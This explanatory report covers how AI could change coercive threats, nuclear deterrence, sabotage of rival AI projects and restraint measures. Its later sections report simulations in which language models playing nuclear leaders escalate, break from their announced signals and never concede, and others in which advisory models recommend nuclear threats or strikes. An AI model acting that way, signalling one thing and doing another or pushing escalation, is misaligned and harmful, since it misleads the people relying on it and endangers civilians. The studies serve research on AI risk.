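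Showing the software to the target would solve this problem but might make the software ineffective. Joe Burton, a security researcher interviewed by Wilner and colleagues, said that Cold War deterrence worked "because we knew what a nuclear explosion looked like", and that nobody has an equivalent for AI. But Richard Pinch, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, warned that revealing capabilities risks "educating the adversary" about what to watch for. Anthony Finkelstein, then Britain's chief scientific adviser for national security, wanted opponents to know that a system exists but not how it works.

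Even a government willing to disclose its AI capabilities would find it hard to explain how much they add to its military power. As The National Interest points out, no measure of AI capability is comparable to a count of tanks, missiles or submarines. A target may dismiss an impressive demonstration as staged, or fear abilities the software doesn't have.

Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when it could be duplicated and when the opponent may be unable to counter it. Much targeting and surveillance software seems not to meet the second condition, since an opponent that understands it can try decoys, false data or a change of routine.

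Revealing a capability can still help a state in a crisis. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu use formal models and historical cases to identify three reasons a state might do so: to avoid taking direct military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that governments should consider how to reveal a capability as well as whether to. It notes that compatible messages from officials and technology companies can make commitments about AI more credible, but that several signals sent together can contradict each other.

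A state can also demonstrate its software by using it in a war against someone else. Future targets can then judge the software by its results instead of the state's claims, but they can also study it and prepare for it.

### Checking compliance and trusting the coercer

Surveillance could help a threat succeed by revealing compliance that the coercer would otherwise miss, as Iraq's opponents missed Iraq's compliance before 2003. If software can confirm that troops have left a disputed area, the coercer has less reason to suspect cheating and keep up the pressure. The two sides could also divide a settlement into smaller steps, with the coercer giving something in return each time it sees that a step is complete.

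Remote monitoring works best for things that sensors can detect from outside, such as tanks and large construction sites. Inspectors may need on-site access to check a laboratory or a computer program. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, cited in a War on the Rocks article on verifying AI agreements, argue that this need for access makes arms control rare. States need enough access to judge compliance, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that an opponent could exploit in a later war.

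A target that lets the coercer watch its missile bases to prove that it has disarmed might also be helping the coercer choose what to strike. AI could ease this trade-off if its analysis of satellite images made some inspections unnecessary. It could also worsen the trade-off, because software may extract military information from data that inspectors collected for another purpose.

Checking the target's behaviour does not show what the coercer will do next. The target may be able to watch an invasion force withdraw, especially if AI helps it analyse commercial satellite images. But it cannot see whether the coercer has stopped using targeting software, which could be run from anywhere.

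In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe two further difficulties for a state that promises restraint while expecting a very large AI advantage. A penalty that would stop it from breaking its word today may seem trivial once it is much stronger. Its aims may also change, because new leaders take over or greater power makes current leaders more ambitious. These difficulties would presumably be milder for a smaller advantage in surveillance or targeting. Patell and Guest also note that a country unsure whether the advantage will arrive needs less reassurance than one that is certain it will.

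### When weaker states have cheap weapons too

The coercer's savings may not last if the target also buys drones and AI. Smaller states can now license advanced models from companies instead of building their own (Mishra et al.).

Horowitz and Kahn, in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, call the large-scale use of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons "precise mass". By their figures, an Iranian Shahed-136 drone costs between $20,000 and $50,000, and an advanced Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. Lockheed Martin made about 600 of these interceptors in 2025. By 2 March 2026, in the first days of the war, the United Arab Emirates alone had reported 689 Iranian drones aimed at it. The Shahed is not strictly an autonomous weapon, because its operators choose the target, but it shows how a weaker state can make a war expensive for a stronger one.

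Suppose the target's drones raise the coercer's cost of war from 0.05 back to 0.15. The threshold returns to 0.50, and with τ at 0.6 the coercer again asks for 0.65 and gets it. Threats against the target succeed more often even though it is better armed, because the coercer asks for less.

That result requires the coercer to understand what the drones can do. If it still expects to lose 0.05 from the fighting itself, it will demand 0.85 and fail 60 percent of the time. Its average gain will be 0.61, less than it could have gained from a safe demand. Software and small drones are easier to hide than tanks, so the target also has to find a way to show its capability without compromising it.

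According to the Hoover Institution, some researchers consider the spread of drones highly consequential, while others argue that drones only copy what advanced armed forces could already do. Hoover interprets the war in Ukraine as showing that even fairly cheap systems can inflict significant losses on a superior force, but only if the weaker side can field, replace and adapt them quickly. A target that has bought a few hundred drones but cannot replace them might increase the coercer's losses in the first weeks of a war, but not after that.

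Weak actors can also use cheap weapons to make threats. The Houthis' attacks in the Red Sea cost shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars, according to War on the Rocks, but did not achieve their aim. A weak coercer that can do damage at low cost may face much the same difficulties as a strong one.

### Using force without making a threat

A state that expects few losses from using force may also choose a fait accompli over a demand that would warn the target. The lower its expected losses, the smaller the advantage of an agreement over fighting. In the original example, an agreement worth 0.65 to the coercer is 0.20 better than fighting if its war losses are 0.15, but only 0.10 better if they are 0.05.

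Suppose a warning would give the target time to dig in, cutting the coercer's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.45. If war costs the coercer 0.15, a surprise attack is worth 0.45 to it, but it can safely get 0.50 by making a demand, so it makes the demand. If war costs it 0.05, a surprise attack is worth 0.55. With τ at 0.6, the most it can expect from a demand is 0.52, so it attacks.

The RAND dissertation comes closest to studying this choice, using a game-theoretic model in which major powers confront each other over a third country. In that model, autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, reducing the economic cost of war and increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, but each would give American competitors slightly more reason to use force against the third country.

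RAND suggests that the United States could reduce this danger by using new technology to improve its chances of winning and to lower the cost of mobilising, instead of concentrating on lowering the cost of fighting. This could make its promise to defend the third country more credible. The recommendation is about deterrence, but it also matters for compellent threats. If other states are likely to respond quickly and effectively to a seizure, a state that wants land has more reason to demand it before trying to seize it.

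## Whether AI could expose nuclear forces or give one state a decisive lead

A coercer with better weapons can expect to lose less in a war, unless the target can retaliate with nuclear weapons. If even a few of these weapons survived an attack, they could destroy the coercer's cities, however well its drones and software had performed. Analysts call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability.

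Nuclear weapons limit coercion, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A government that presses a nuclear-armed opponent over its territory or the survival of its regime risks nuclear escalation. The outcome then depends less on which side is stronger than on which cares more and will accept more risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most.

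### What a disarming attack would require

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to take away a state's second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy its whole arsenal at once, cut the communications its leaders use to order a launch, or build missile defences that stop any surviving missiles.

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks that hide in tunnels and under bridges and move at night or under cloud, so an attacker trying to destroy either arsenal must know where each truck is when the attacking warheads arrive. The attacker must also hit everything almost simultaneously, because any launcher it leaves for later can fire. Missing a single submarine could leave the defender with as many as 200 warheads.

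Suppose the target has 50 mobile launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 50 is that chance raised to the 50th power.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 5% |

To be 99 percent sure of destroying every launcher, the attacker would need a 99.98 percent chance of destroying each one. Missile defences would help. If each launcher held one missile and the defences stopped four out of five surviving missiles, a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher would protect the attacker as well as a 99 percent chance would without defences. That would still leave a 39 percent chance of at least one missile getting through.

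In reality, the launchers' chances of survival would be linked. If the target adopted camouflage that the attacker's software had never seen, the software might miss every launcher. In the extreme case, where the launchers all survive or are all destroyed, a 95 percent success rate would mean a 5 percent chance that all 50 survive, instead of a 92 percent chance that at least one does. The attacker could not find out beforehand how closely the launchers' chances were linked, because nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's entire arsenal.

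Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order the commander to fire if an attack has destroyed the country.

### Whether AI could find the weapons

RAND warned in 2018 of a "significant potential" for AI to undermine nuclear security, according to a press account reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project. Lieber and Press (2017) had argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology was already making arsenals harder to hide and protect. States had protected their arsenals by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, and by concealing them. According to a conference abstract with the same title, more accurate weapons have undercut hardening, and remote sensing has undercut concealment. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its ability to destroy other countries' nuclear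 forces.

Pimpale (2026) makes a newer argument in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, that a disarming attack has always been physically possible but prohibitively expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. By the mid-2030s, AI could do much of the design, testing and paperwork that makes military hardware expensive. If that cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for a missile, the side building interceptors would have the advantage.

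The savings could also pay for large satellite networks. Satellite radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and lasers can detect a stationary one at depths of up to about 200 metres in clear weather. Pimpale accepts that satellites would give only occasional sightings, and that following a submarine continuously would require underwater drones.

Pimpale expects AI to cut engineering and administration costs, which make up much of the spending in two rocket companies' accounts. Those accounts don't show how large the cuts will be. The argument also holds only if the rival's costs stay high. A rival only slightly behind in AI could use similar savings to build more missiles and decoys.

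Winter-Levy and Lalwani think retaliation will probably remain credible. Submarines are hard to detect because radar barely penetrates seawater, and sound reaches listeners distorted and mixed with ship noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, but covering the oceans would take enormous numbers of underwater drones, some in waters where the other side could sabotage them. A submarine's owner can also jam the sensors or confuse them with recordings of submarines. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick's view that missile submarines should stay reliable for at least another 20 years.

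The case that AI could expose nuclear forces is stronger for those on land. The United States probably has more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. Software trained on this material could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search and bombard. But the defender can respond with netting, decoys and faster trucks, none of which requires advanced AI. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), Fearon thinks countermeasures would work even against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

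These countermeasures take time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Navy never came close to being able to destroy all of them at once, but the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. If AI advanced faster than a rival could respond, a similar period might be more dangerous. A rival can see a satellite network or a missile shield under construction, but it may not notice that an opponent has become much better at analysing the data it already collects.

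### Whether a nuclear advantage would make threats work

An attacker that could destroy 90 percent of its opponent's nuclear arsenal might still lose several cities to retaliation. The most common view among academics is that this makes the advantage nearly worthless. But American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that a state that can limit its losses can make more believable threats.

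The historical record gives this second view little support. Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that having nuclear weapons, or having more of them, makes compellent threats more successful. But none of the states in their data had a proven ability to disarm a nuclear-armed rival, so the record cannot rule out Pimpale's expectation that a state with that ability would have "enormous leverage".

Downes and Glaser expect a large nuclear advantage to help a coercer when it surprises the target, as the atomic bomb surprised Japan. A secret breakthrough in finding launchers could also surprise the target, but the target would move its launchers as soon as the coercer revealed the breakthrough. Such a breakthrough is therefore more useful for a surprise attack than for a threat.

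The target might also doubt that the coercer trusts its own software. Lalwani asks whether an American president, told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon, would believe it and risk American cities by acting on it. If the president would have doubts, Chinese leaders could anticipate them.

The coercer would find it even harder to assure the target that giving in would end the demands, because a target that could be disarmed would have no way to stop the next one. The target would have good reason to hide its weapons better, or to fire them before it lost them.

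### Why rivals might strike or build first

Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis. Horowitz (2026) expects states confident in their second strike to be less likely to integrate AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. States that lack this confidence may also let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or drive their missile trucks faster, which makes accidents more likely.

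States can also build more weapons, an obvious answer to better sensors. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to modernise their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence, though these plans have causes besides AI.

A state that expects to fall far behind might go to war before its rival's lead becomes decisive. Suppose two states equally share something worth 1 a year, so each gets 0.5, and both look ten years ahead. If one of them builds very powerful AI in the first year, it can take everything from then on. Going to war now would give the lagging state an even chance of holding the whole thing for ten years, with losses worth 2. War is therefore worth (0.5 × 10) − 2 = 3 to the lagging state.

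If the other state is sure it will lose its share after the first year, waiting is worth only 0.5 to it. Even if the leader offered it the whole prize for that year, waiting would be worth only 1, so it would still fight. If it is unsure, waiting is worth 0.5 plus 4.5 times the chance of keeping its share, so it prefers to wait as long as it puts the chance of losing that share below 44 percent.

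The damage a war would do matters just as much. If the leader could retaliate with nuclear weapons, a war might harm the lagging state as much as losing five years of the prize, or more. War would then be worth nothing to the lagging state, so it would wait even if it expected to lose the race. Analysts disagree widely about how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end, and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

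### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A lagging state could also threaten to sabotage the leader's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to use such threats to prevent any rival from gaining sole control of superintelligence, starting with mild interference and escalating if necessary. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

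They describe this as deterrence, and a warning not to begin fully automated AI research would be a deterrent threat. But a demand to halt a project already under way is compellence. The most likely demands may be of this second kind, because most leading AI companies already plan to automate their research, according to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025).

The coercer seems able to do at least some damage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. But in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage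 is a more believable threat because it is less likely to start a war, but it may only delay the rival's project.

The demand is very large, because a government that believes superintelligence will decide its future would be giving up what it most wants. Iskander Rehman and other RAND critics add that a state loses its project whether it halts or suffers a successful attack. If the attack might fail and would do no other harm, the state is better off continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful if it made a rival choose safer methods or spend money on protecting its data centres. This is a smaller demand, which is more likely to succeed.

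The target also needs to know what it must stop doing. Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating fully automated AI research as the line, and argue that a vague line can still work. Their example is American generals threatening a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. That threat is deterrent, so an opponent can comply by not attacking the power grid. But a company that already uses AI in most of its research would have to guess how much of that use to give up, and the coercer would have to see inside the company's data centres to know whether the company had complied.

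Assurance may be the biggest obstacle, because a state that halts its project would have to trust the coercer not to build superintelligence during the pause. Hendrycks and Khoja write that states cannot trust a rival's promise not to use superintelligence against them. They hope the threats will lead to inspections on both sides, which would make it easier to trust that the other side has stopped. A demand for mutual inspections and a shared limit therefore looks more promising than a demand that one side stop.

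Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage can work even if nobody knows who did it. Anonymous sabotage could slow a project, but it is closer to brute force than to coercion, because a target that doesn't know who attacked it, or why, can't end the attacks by complying.

### How a leading state could show restraint

Patell and Guest think Hendrycks and Khoja give up on trust too early. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

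Spending money to prove good intentions would not work. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a war while it builds its AI, so it would pay too. A promise with a penalty attached is better, but in their model it restrains an aggressive state only if the penalty is at least as large as the gains from domination. Audience costs at home are unlikely to be that large, and a dominant state might no longer care what other governments think. Patell and Guest therefore look for stronger measures and suggest combining several:

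| Measure | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| War powers law | The president must consult Congress before using force | An AI-enabled strike could be covert, or fall outside the law's definition of armed conflict |
| Rules built into AI systems | The systems refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty | Users may get round the rules, and rivals can't rule out secret systems |
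| Escrow | The United States keeps many of its AI chips in another country, which can seize or destroy them | The chips may be worth less than domination, or the United States may take them back by force |
| "Active shields" | Weapons fire only if an enemy attacks, or stop working inside its borders | Either side may deceive the sensors, and the rest of the arsenal has no such limits |
| Automatic shutdown | A detected first strike disables American military data centres | An enemy may fake the signal, and new systems may lack the trigger |

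The 2015 Iran agreement set a rough precedent for automatic punishment. If a party reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest admit that the last three measures in the table are speculative, and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today. Changing the rules for secret weapons programmes could also backfire by suggesting that new AI weapons were on the way.

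Even imperfect restraint measures could prevent a war if the lagging state is undecided. Suppose the lagging state in the ten-year example thinks the leader has an 80 percent chance of building powerful AI and would certainly use it to take everything. It prefers war because 80 percent is above the 44 percent threshold. If restraint measures persuade it that there is only a 50 percent chance the leader would use the AI this way, its estimated chance of losing its share falls to 40 percent, which is below the threshold, so it waits.

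The United States would also have trouble reassuring its rivals, who remember Qaddafi's fall and the US withdrawal from the Iran agreement.

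## Experiments and simulations in which a machine makes or carries out the threat

Patell and Guest considered machines that would hold a powerful state to its promises. A machine could also hold a state to its threats. Nuclear threats against a nuclear-armed opponent are hard to believe because carrying them out would invite retaliation. They are easier to believe if a computer controls the launch and is programmed to disregard retaliation.

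During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one and had lost its link to the country's leaders, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. A person still made the final decision, and the aim was to guarantee retaliation, not to win concessions.

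Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a fully automated system could also help an aggressor. They take the idea of tying hands further than usual. A leader who makes a public threat or puts missiles on high alert still has to decide to launch them, but a leader with an automated system already running would have to decide to stop it.

### A Russian threat over Estonia

The test used a scenario set in 2030. Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin publicly warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In the first version, the warning is ambiguous because it does not mention nuclear weapons.

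In the explicit versions, Putin also says that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other Russian AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order.

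Schwartz and Horowitz first showed the scenario to 800 UK citizens in September 2023. Everyone read the ambiguous version and then one of the explicit ones. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line rose from 35 percent after the ambiguous threat to 56 percent after an explicit one. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent.

Automation added to the effect. People who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20 percent compared with 10.9 percent).

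Participants in the first study were told explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. A real system might include an override, so Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that statement when they repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on support for crossing the line was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

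In October 2024 they put the same wording to 117 British members of Parliament (MPs), who read all three versions:

| Average answer from MPs | Ambiguous threat | Explicit threat, not automated | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of nuclear use by mistake if NATO does not cross it | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

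The MPs did not find the automated threat noticeably more credible, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. The sample was small, and this difference amounts to ten or eleven people.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with it. If the worst outcome is nuclear war, that extra uncertainty may be reason enough to hold back. Alternatively, MPs may have thought that an unprecedented machine would make it easier to justify to voters why they backed down. The experiment tested neither explanation. If the second is right, automation helps the coercer by giving the target's leaders an excuse, even if they find the threat no more believable.

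Fear of accidents could help or hurt the coercer. In the first public study, automation raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by more than 13 points, though it made no clear difference among MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this fear might encourage a target to back down. But it also weakens the assurance that a target will be safe if it complies, because the machine might still fire by mistake. The MPs estimated that respecting the red line would reduce the chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if the threat was not automated and by about 11 if it was, so automation gave them no more safety in return for backing down.

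Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Among the public, they made Russia seem more dangerous, increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation did not measurably add to these effects.

### Whether automation would help to compel

Schwartz and Horowitz call it "somewhat subjective" whether Russia's threat is deterrent or compellent. The threat could count as deterrent because NATO has not yet attacked, or as compellent because Russia wants NATO to abandon an existing commitment to defend its members.

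Under Sechser's rules, the threat in this experiment is closer to deterrence, because Russia has already seized what it wants and NATO can comply by doing nothing. The experiment therefore suggests that automation could help a state keep the gains from a fait accompli, but it is weaker evidence that automation could make a target hand something over.

A compellent threat would be harder to automate than a deterrent one. An early-warning system only has to detect an attack, but a machine that enforced a demand for withdrawal would have to recognise compliance, including when only some of the troops had left. The coercer would also need a way to switch the machine off once the target complied. A target that knew about the switch could hope that the coercer would use it even without compliance, so the threat would lose some of its advantage over an ordinary one.

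The coercer would also have to prove that the machine existed. In the experiment, intelligence agencies supplied that proof. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) acknowledges that a real government would be unlikely to reveal its source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation helped in a crisis, governments would also have reason to pretend they had it. The claim might be more believable from a state that was losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust the army. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a target might consider backing down even if it was not certain the machine existed.

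A target that believed the claim might attack the computer instead of giving in. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players exploited a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system when they had the chance. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack.

Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects they found modest, and think most leaders are unlikely to automate a nuclear launch. They recommend a treaty against such automation but concede that compliance might be impossible to verify.

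### Losing a drone and losing a crew

A coercer can also use machines to make a conventional threat less risky for its own people. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in its airspace in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Many things besides the crew could explain the different responses. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tried to isolate the crew's effect by running the same war game with seven teams of three to five people, 28 in all, who had military experience. They played American planners advising a commander. In the scenario, Katunia, a fictional state in a border dispute with an American ally, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was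 crewed and all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to draw up a response.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes anyway, random assignment would have put all three in the group that lost a crew only one time in 35.

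Rapporteurs' records of the discussions help to explain the choices. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, one asking, "Where do you bury the survivors?" On a team that had lost a crew, an army colonel said that "the gloves are off". But even these teams tried to limit the danger. One chose to strike a single missile site from friendly airspace, and another picked hangars where it expected few casualties.

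Drone losses also worried players more than Lin-Greenberg had expected. Some feared that ignoring the attack would invite another, perhaps on a crewed aircraft. Their teams proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force, and one threatened strikes if Katunia attacked again.

In a separate survey of 158 American officers, respondents also favoured milder retaliation for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Deaths alone therefore do not explain the difference. Both samples were from the American military, however, and an elected leader might face more public pressure to respond.

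This restraint makes a drone a weaker tripwire than a crewed aircraft. In another of Lin-Greenberg's war games, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones than its crewed aircraft. A coercer that sends drones may have to accept losing some, or show in another way that it is prepared to fight.

The Predator had a remote crew, so these games do not test how people respond to autonomous weapons. Losing an autonomous aircraft would presumably provoke as little anger as losing a Predator, since neither has anyone on board. It is less clear how a government would respond if an autonomous aircraft fired first and its owner called the shot a malfunction. Schwartz and Horowitz leave the effect of automation on conventional threats to future research.

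### Language models as leaders

In these experiments, people made all the decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) instead had language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 18 games against each other and three against copies of themselves, with 329 turns in total. Their developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

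The two fictional states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more nuclear weapons and the other a larger army. On each turn, both models assess the situation and predict the opponent's next move. Each then chooses a signal (its stated intention) and an action, which may differ from the signal. The 30 possible actions range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and population centres. Both sides act at the same time, and accidents occasionally turn a nuclear-level action into a more severe one.

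The models made 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27 percent). GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude made 34, with similar success rates of 27 and 29 percent.

These rates are not comparable to Sechser's 41 percent. Many of the threats were deterrent, such as a warning of retaliation if the opponent used nuclear weapons, and a deterrent threat can succeed without any de-escalation. An opponent may also de-escalate for reasons unrelated to the threat.

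GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals about 75 percent of the time, Claude's 72 percent and Gemini's 50 percent. When GPT-5.2 departed from its signals, it usually did less than it had announced. Claude mostly kept to its signals at low levels of escalation but often went further at higher ones. In one game, GPT-5.2 threatened "appropriate measures" if Claude used nuclear weapons. Claude was already using nuclear weapons that turn, while GPT-5.2 went no further than nuclear signalling.

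Payne argues that opponents learned to discount GPT-5.2's threats and take Claude's seriously. The models' written assessments of each other support this, but the nearly equal success rates of the two models' threats do not. Claude's reputation for following through seems to have brought it little immediate compliance, though it may have helped in other ways.

### The effect of deadlines

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns. The table leaves out games in which a model played itself:

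| Games won | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Two of the games with a deadline ended in all-out nuclear war after an accident made GPT-5.2's chosen action more severe. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once.

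In these games, the side with more territory at the deadline won, so a model that was behind had little to lose by gambling. The Security Council's deadline for Iraq, by contrast, was a date for compliance. The scenarios also had different stories. In one deadline scenario, the models were told that the opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Payne accepts that the deadline's effect cannot be fully separated from the story's.

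A real ultimatum could still create a similar danger. A target that expects to lose everything when the deadline passes may prefer a desperate attack to waiting, particularly if it does not believe that complying would save it.

### Why the models never gave in

No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 percent of the models' choices. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to capitulate.

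The game's rules may explain much of this. Each turn, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough territorial lead wins the game. An AI model that conceded would lose territory and get nothing in return. In the bargaining model, both sides can find a settlement they prefer to war, but Payne's game has no such settlement. In one scenario, the instructions also discouraged concessions by warning that a leader who backed down would lose allies.

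Models also escalate under other rules. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulation in which models ran eight countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions, including negotiation. All the models escalated at first, even when the simulation began without an invasion or cyberattack, and none de-escalated over the 14 days.

The simulation closest to a compellent threat is in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026). Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland and three other parties in 3,604 games about a real dispute, American efforts to acquire Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. The United States acquired the island peacefully in only 1.9 percent of games, and only three of the models ever did so. Prompts that stressed Greenland's right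 to self-determination reduced escalation almost to its normal level, at least in English.

These results fit Haun's argument that states rarely give up territory under threat. But the models' training data may have included commentary on the Greenland dispute, which could have influenced their choices. A country can also sell territory without being threatened, so a peaceful acquisition is not necessarily the result of a successful threat.

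### Language models as advisers

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model is more likely to influence a threat by advising the people who make it. *Managing Escalation* gives the example of an American command that feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as advisers of this kind. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the model recommended one of five actions to a nuclear-armed state: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the state and the wording, and gave each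 prompt to each model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models recommended this most often when the state was North Korea. Three did so more often when extra sentences stressed that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option.

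The models were also inconsistent, with all five answers to an escalation prompt agreeing only 43 percent of the time. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an official who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and could show the president only that answer.

The language of the prompt can also affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had nine models play a country with nuclear weapons against one without, and varied only the prompt's language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. Two governments that prompt the same model in different languages could therefore receive different advice about the same crisis.

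How such advice affects a threat depends on how much leaders rely on it. The automation bias that Erskine and Miller warn about may be stronger when a model's fluent answers look like the result of careful judgement. These simulations cannot test this because no human leader took part.

### Comparing people with models

The British MPs became more cautious after an explicit nuclear threat, while Payne's models usually kept escalating. This difference doesn't show that models are more aggressive than people, because the MPs were answering questions about a possible nuclear attack on their own country, while the models were playing a game that rewarded escalation.

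Giving people and models the same crisis allows a fairer comparison. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that did this with a conflict between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, and their answers did not vary meaningfully with the kind of opponent they faced. This insensitivity to the opponent would be a serious weakness in a coercer, who needs to judge how resolved a particular target is. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) also gave people and models identical prompts, in four geopolitical simulations, but the people were business students.

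These studies don't show how a real government would respond to an automated threat, or how it would use a model's advice while making one. The MPs' answers have the usual limits of a survey experiment. Unlike real leaders, the models faced no risk of losing a city or being removed from office for starting a war.

Real governments also choose when to automate, whereas the researchers assigned automation at random. A state might hand control of its nuclear weapons to a computer because it was losing a war or feared a first strike. Its opponent would then be responding to that choice as well as to the machine, and might decide that the state was too desperate to push further or too dangerous to leave alone.

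## Threats and AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

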